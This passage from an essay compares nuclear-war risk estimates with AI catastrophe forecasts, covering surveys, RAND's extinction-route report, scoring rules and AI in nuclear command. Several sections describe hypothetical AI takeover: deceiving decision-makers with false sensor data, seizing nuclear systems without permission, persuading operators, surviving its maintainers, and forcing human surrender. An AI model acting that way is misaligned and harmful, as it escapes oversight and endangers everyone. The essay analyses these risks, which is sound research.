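| Tournament, nuclear experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 1 in 180 | Whatever participants had read |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 1 in 1,400 | Whatever participants had read |
| 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 10,000 | Both nuclear-winter groups and studies of survival, weighed by judgement |
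| Grilo | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 2.2 billion | Two soot estimates and a crop model, but nothing for the last step |

The estimates in the table are for different events. A reader who agreed with Grilo that direct extinction is very unlikely thought he had left out most of the existential risk. A war that destroyed the NATO countries and Russia could release stocks of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in permanent control of the world. 80,000 Hours was unsure whether such effects would make later catastrophes more or less likely, since survivors might also become more careful. It guessed that they add no more to the existential risk than famine does. Climate and crop models do not cover these effects, so better science could settle the nuclear-winter dispute without changing Ord's figure.

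### Scouras's objection

Scouras doubts that anyone can fully assess the consequences of nuclear war. The US government spent billions of dollars studying nuclear effects, mainly blast and similar damage, because military planners needed to know whether a bomb would destroy its target. It paid somewhat less attention to fire, which is hard to predict, though one defence agency tried hard to model it. Nobody has adequately studied the social and economic effects. He concludes that analysts can give only a lower limit for the harm. He also says that the US Department of Defense leaves nuclear winter out of its planning.

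He is nevertheless certain that any credible nuclear war would leave enough survivors to repopulate the earth. This is in tension with his view that the consequences are too uncertain to assess. The two claims are compatible if the death toll could be anywhere from millions to billions but would fall well short of everyone. Oman's answer and the studies of Australia and New Zealand support that upper limit, but they are better evidence that extinction is very unlikely than that it is impossible.

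His main objection is that analysts often do not know whether a policy would reduce the risk or increase it, so they cannot rank policies by their benefits. Smaller arsenals would make the worst war less deadly, but might make war more likely by weakening deterrence. Suppose halving the American and Russian arsenals cut the soot from an all-out war from 150 million tonnes to 75 million, but raised the yearly chance of war by a quarter. By the crop study's figures, the food supply in the second year would rise from 1,080 calories a day to about 2,030, just enough for everyone if people shared it. The benefit of the cut would then far outweigh the added risk of war. But if Reisner and colleagues are right that most soot soon rains out, neither the full nor the halved arsenals would cause a global famine, and the harm from a higher chance of war could outweigh the benefit of fewer explosions.

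So the case for such a cut can depend on how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke rises. Scouras wants the Defense Department to study nuclear winter for this reason, and sees no fundamental barrier to understanding it better without nuclear tests. Surveys of urban fuel and measurements of smoke from large fires would help a donor choose between policies more than another estimate of extinction risk would.

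## What the nuclear case implies for estimates of AI risk

Fire scientists can estimate how much soot a burning city makes, but it is less clear who can estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems, while specialists in fields such as nuclear command, biology, computer security and political institutions know how those systems could do harm, and few people have both kinds of knowledge.

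ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes one person on each side of the debate over AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a computer-security researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, called such scenarios "sci-fi" and thought AI companies find them useful for recruiting. His job is a good reason to trust him about hacking, but a weaker one to trust him about whether future systems will obey their operators.

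Estimates of AI risk may not all refer to the same event. People in the industry call their estimate "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His comparison doesn't put a useful limit on the risk from AI, because estimates of the chance that nuclear war will end humanity by 2100 differ by a factor of more than ten million.

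### Whom the surveys asked

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. These figures are now dated because participants made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

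AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on the risk of extinction from AI, almost the same as the gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters on extinction from nuclear war. But the Forecasting Research Institute found less disagreement about nuclear risk overall. The AI experts also disagreed widely with each other, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

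In 2023, a group called AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of machine-learning researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though one way of reaching an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it.

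In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a three-year panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* adds industry leaders and policy researchers. This is a wider group than AI Impacts surveyed. These categories don't specifically include virologists or former missile officers, though some of the policy researchers may have such a background.

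In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

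| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress (median expert) | Rapid progress (median expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The threshold is the same as in the tournament's nuclear question, to which nuclear experts gave an 8% probability by 2100. So AI experts consider AI, if it progresses rapidly, about as dangerous as nuclear experts considered nuclear weapons in 2022. Both groups were judging the danger they study, and may exaggerate it.

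In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. That leaves roughly 5% for causes other than AI, which is less than the nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons alone. But AI and other causes can overlap. If an AI system falsely reports an attack and a nuclear war follows, one forecaster may attribute the war to AI and another to nuclear weapons. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

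Producing a single figure requires a probability for each scenario, but the institute misinterpreted the panel's first answers. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to label it rapid, could have given much the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The institute then revised the report and its announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Finding the mistake required careful reading but no knowledge of AI. Similarly, a good part of the disagreement about London came from the wording of a question about evacuation.

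The 2026 survey also asked about much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%, the reverse of the nuclear surveys, where the public was the most worried and superforecasters the least. Superforecasters therefore do not give low figures to every kind of disaster. Judging by their 2022 forecasts, they mainly doubt that harm from AI would grow large enough to threaten humanity.

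### RAND takes the routes one at a time

RAND, where analysts worked out much of the theory of deterrence, tried another approach in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines what an AI system would have to do to cause extinction by each of three routes. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The team consisted of a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, so the report is better evidence about the route-by-route method than about what a virologist or a missile officer would add.

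| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too scattered | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | Possible, likelihood unknown |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to hide their production | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

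RAND agrees with Scouras that some people would survive a nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system aimed every warhead at the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But people would isolate themselves, so to cause extinction, something would have to find and kill the survivors.

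Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report also says it is unclear how AI would help bring this about.

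RAND concludes that an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. RAND does not estimate how likely any of these are. The four are not independent, so a forecaster who multiplied a separate probability for each could underestimate the risk. Giving each a 10% chance would produce an estimate of 1 in 10,000. But if a single advance with a 10% chance would bring the last three together, and the goal has a 10% chance given that advance, the probability of all four is 1 in 100.

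The list is more useful as a set of warning signs, like the conventional war that Scoblic added to the London forecast. For instance, governments can watch whether data centres and power stations still need human staff.

### What RAND leaves out

Vermeer's team at RAND asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. Machine-learning researchers study the second question, including how AI systems acquire goals and whether they hide them. The survey respondents included many people who know about AI systems' goals and few who know about pathogens, while RAND consulted roughly the opposite mix of experts.

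The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that a system much more intelligent than humans would not be limited to the three routes to extinction that RAND chose. Nor would it need to kill everybody to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about 0.01% of the Dutch population. After a similar surrender to an AI system, extinction could follow at any time and by any method.

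Rotterdam is a poor measure of how much force such a takeover requires, because a large German army had already invaded the country. But the objection to RAND's scope is sound. A world permanently controlled by machines would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, and RAND's report doesn't set an upper limit on that risk. A reader replied to the Observatory that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, which is also true.

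According to ABC News, RAND found that AI could not cause nuclear use "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments put AI into the decision chain. RAND also considered combinations of threats, in which a less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

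Nuclear scholars have had eighty years to develop doctrines, study archives and argue about crises. The study of AI risk has no comparable history, and specialists' knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. Schelling's 1958 argument about surprise attack still applies to today's missiles, whereas a machine-learning researcher who stopped reading in 2022 would know little about the systems of 2026.

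AI forecasters have one advantage in that they can often find out quickly whether they were right. The panel forecasts benchmark scores, company spending and new laws. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel began repeating earlier questions in 2026, so readers can also see how opinions change.

Cybercrime is a good example. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which is growth of about 14% and 22% a year. So even if AI matches the best humans at everything by 2030, the median expert expects reported losses to grow more slowly than they did from 2022 to 2025. There may be a good reason for this, but a specialist in computer crime would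 probably have asked what it was. The forecasts can be checked against the FBI's yearly figures.

It is harder to write a question that captures what matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had predicted almost exactly this intervention would have got no credit.

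The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind but deny that a good record on them shows whom to believe about extinction. One of their reasons is that scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

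These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the difference in skill. Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%. The better forecaster then gains an average of about 0.0025 per question on the logarithmic score, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.05. The number of questions needed is:

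n ≈ (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

That is still a lot of unlikely events, but a forecasting site could collect them over several years. Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is harder to answer. Skill at predicting elections or benchmarks may not extend to an event unlike any of them. The tournament offers some support for this, because participants' accuracy on settled questions was practically uncorrelated with their views on the risks to 2100.

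### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses, because there are neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory to justify them. An insurer, by contrast, can justify a driver's premium from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small ones and using physics to extrapolate. They also expect the guesses to be too high, partly because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, since a democratic government should justify its restrictions to the people they burden.

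James Acton once declined to estimate the risk of nuclear war for a similar reason, until he saw that officials were already relying on an implicit estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an implicit estimate. They write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if it can't be estimated, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

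A reader could rightly object that an uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify the estimate. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

Another reader pointed out that a risk estimate may already assume efforts to reduce the risk, a problem that also affects nuclear forecasts. An estimate of asteroid risk could be low because astronomers expect to deflect any asteroid on a collision course. If governments cancelled the deflection programme because the estimate was low, the estimate would no longer be correct. AI developers work on controlling their systems as part of making a product, so a forecaster cannot easily say what the risk would be without that work. American officials faced a similar problem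 at Kherson, where their estimate may have led them to prevent the event they were forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that forecasting experts usually do better than domain experts, so anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. The evidence favours forecasters less than they suggest, since specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, and superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's settled questions.

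Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability is misleading but wants to replace it with better numbers. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and two are blank. Based on the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star could reasonably be put at one in three. But the chance could be as low as one in six, if no hidden side has a star, or as high as four in six, if all three do. Lohn calls the lower figure the belief and the higher one the plausibility, and the difference between them is the ignorance.

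He applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.1%. Someone who says 25% might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Someone else might have almost no evidence and assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. Both would report 25%, because their evidence divides in the same proportion.

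Asking for all three figures would make surveys more informative. It would also show a difference in evidence between nuclear risk and AI risk that the medians don't show, because a nuclear specialist's 5% rests on decades of recorded false alarms and crises. The three figures would help less with policy decisions, because a minister could defend almost any policy if a catastrophe had a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

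### What outsiders notice and what they get wrong

Nuclear winter is the best precedent for listening to outsiders about AI. The US government's research on the effects of nuclear weapons had concentrated on blast. In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists, not weapons specialists, raised the possibility that smoke from a nuclear war would ruin the world's harvests. The weapons specialists could have worked this out, but their employers had asked them to study other questions.

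AI companies may have the same blind spot, since they need to know whether a product works for its users. Specialists in the routes to harm may have one too, because their safeguards assume human attackers, who need to eat, sleep and trust one another. For example, RAND's pathogen scenario assumed that an AI system would need capable robots to spread a disease, and the Observatory objected that the system could hire people. Outsiders' early worries about AI have also gained support inside the field. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives have signed a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Vermeer, a sceptic, accepts that developers have seen systems with a capacity for scheming and deception.

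The case against outsiders is that they make mistakes a specialist could correct in minutes, as the London forecasters did about missile defences and the Moscow–Washington hotline. Readers could find these mistakes because the forecasters had published every step of their estimate and the number they gave it.

Most estimates of AI risk are a single number, so nobody can review them that way. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave. Some imagined an AI system that takes over critical equipment by persuading the operators. Others imagined one that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kills humanity by accident. An engineer who runs power stations could assess the first story and a climate scientist the second, but nobody knows how much of the experts' 3% depends on either. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons should lower any estimate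 that relied on AI using them to kill everyone, but nobody can say by how much.

Corrections from specialists could raise the estimates as well as lower them. Scoblic's review of the London forecast raised the figure fifteenfold, though partly for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Someone forecasting AI risk might also raise their estimate after first learning about the industrial gases in RAND's report.

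### More like nuclear winter than nuclear war

*Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than a sudden nuclear attack. In its view, AI disrupts global systems as nuclear winter would, with uncertain effects that build on one another. Its examples are disinformation that destroys trust, social-media algorithms that increase polarisation, and artificial images and video that make it harder for people to agree on what is real. It warns that comparing AI to an attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

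If this is right, the relevant experts are mostly people who study elections, the press, banks and public health, rather than machine-learning researchers or missile officers. The comparison with nuclear winter has limits, because a slow loss of trust doesn't start with a single event, such as a war, that governments can try to prevent. Scientists can also measure how much fuel a city contains, but nobody has a similar measurement for how much disinformation a democracy can survive. On this view, nearly every step in the AI case is social, like the steps at the end of the nuclear winter chain, which had the least research behind them.

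Two recent projects have brought in a wider range of specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants on biosecurity, computer security, nuclear risk and military AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has also funded research on nuclear winter, paid for the workshops. The report makes no single forecast. It suggests that officials ask which past cases a proposal relies on, what evidence would count against it, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. The federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) adds that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers and how they interact.

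The other project is a Lancet commission on threats to health in the 21st century. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the commission forecast the harm from 16 factors plus high blood pressure, each of which it expects to cause the loss of more than a billion years of life over the next 75 years. It lists malicious use of AI separately, as a wildcard. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission considers both malicious use of AI and nuclear war unlikely but potentially catastrophic globally. It makes sense to keep these two risks apart from the ordinary forecasts, because health researchers have very little data on them and good data on tobacco and obesity.

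### AI in nuclear command

AI in nuclear command is the clearest case of a danger that neither kind of specialist can assess alone. RAND's report distinguishes three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a role in the decision. AI could deceive decision-makers with propaganda or false sensor data. Or it could gain control of nuclear systems without permission.

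RAND examined six ways AI could cause a major war and found them unlikely, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight adds another check. Posen and Acton would probably find this too reassuring, since they think wars can escalate despite all three.

Experiments with AI models answer only part of the question. Lohn cites an analysis in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulations had two rival powers, as the world did in about 1960, but today there are more. A machine-learning researcher can find out why the models recommend nuclear use. Nobody knows how far a president would follow such advice, and judging this takes a specialist in crises.

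The two kinds of knowledge also interact. American records from 1977 to 1983 show about one serious false alarm a year. Suppose that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, filters the sensor data and cuts this to one in five years, but officers come to trust the filter and are ten times as likely to believe the remaining alarms. The risk of a mistaken launch then doubles, even though the filter works as intended. The fivefold and tenfold changes are invented. Engineers could estimate the first from tests, but the second depends on how officers train and behave under pressure. Even for the first, engineers would have to train and test the network on simulated attacks, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

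In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, tried to combine specialists and forecasters. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the institute imagined worst-case scenarios, identified trends that would lead to them, and worked with Metaculus to turn those trends into questions. Specialists in nuclear weapons and policy then informed a team of forecasters who were in the top 2% on the site.

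The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by the start of 2028, and 15% for China. They thought China was more likely to do it, because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace, but the question also required public evidence by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of using a network and a 35% chance of this becoming public if it did, which makes 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, which makes about 11%. Someone who read only the final figures would wrongly conclude that the forecasters thought the United States was more likely to use a network.

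Secrecy affected other questions too. The forecasters gave an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028, but generally thought the true chance was higher and that outsiders might never hear of a test. They also debated at length whether a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops in 2020 met the definition in another question, because nobody could tell from public sources exactly where it happened.

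A nuclear specialist would also object that the question about neural networks counts a network that removes noise from a signal the same as one that selects targets, although the second would worry most people far more. The forecasters expected the limited uses, such as noise removal and planning missile trajectories, with older systems checking the results. The project did not estimate how much any of these uses would change the chance of war, which a government would need to know before deciding whether to ban them. The question could also stay open until 2038, whereas many AI forecasts resolve within months.
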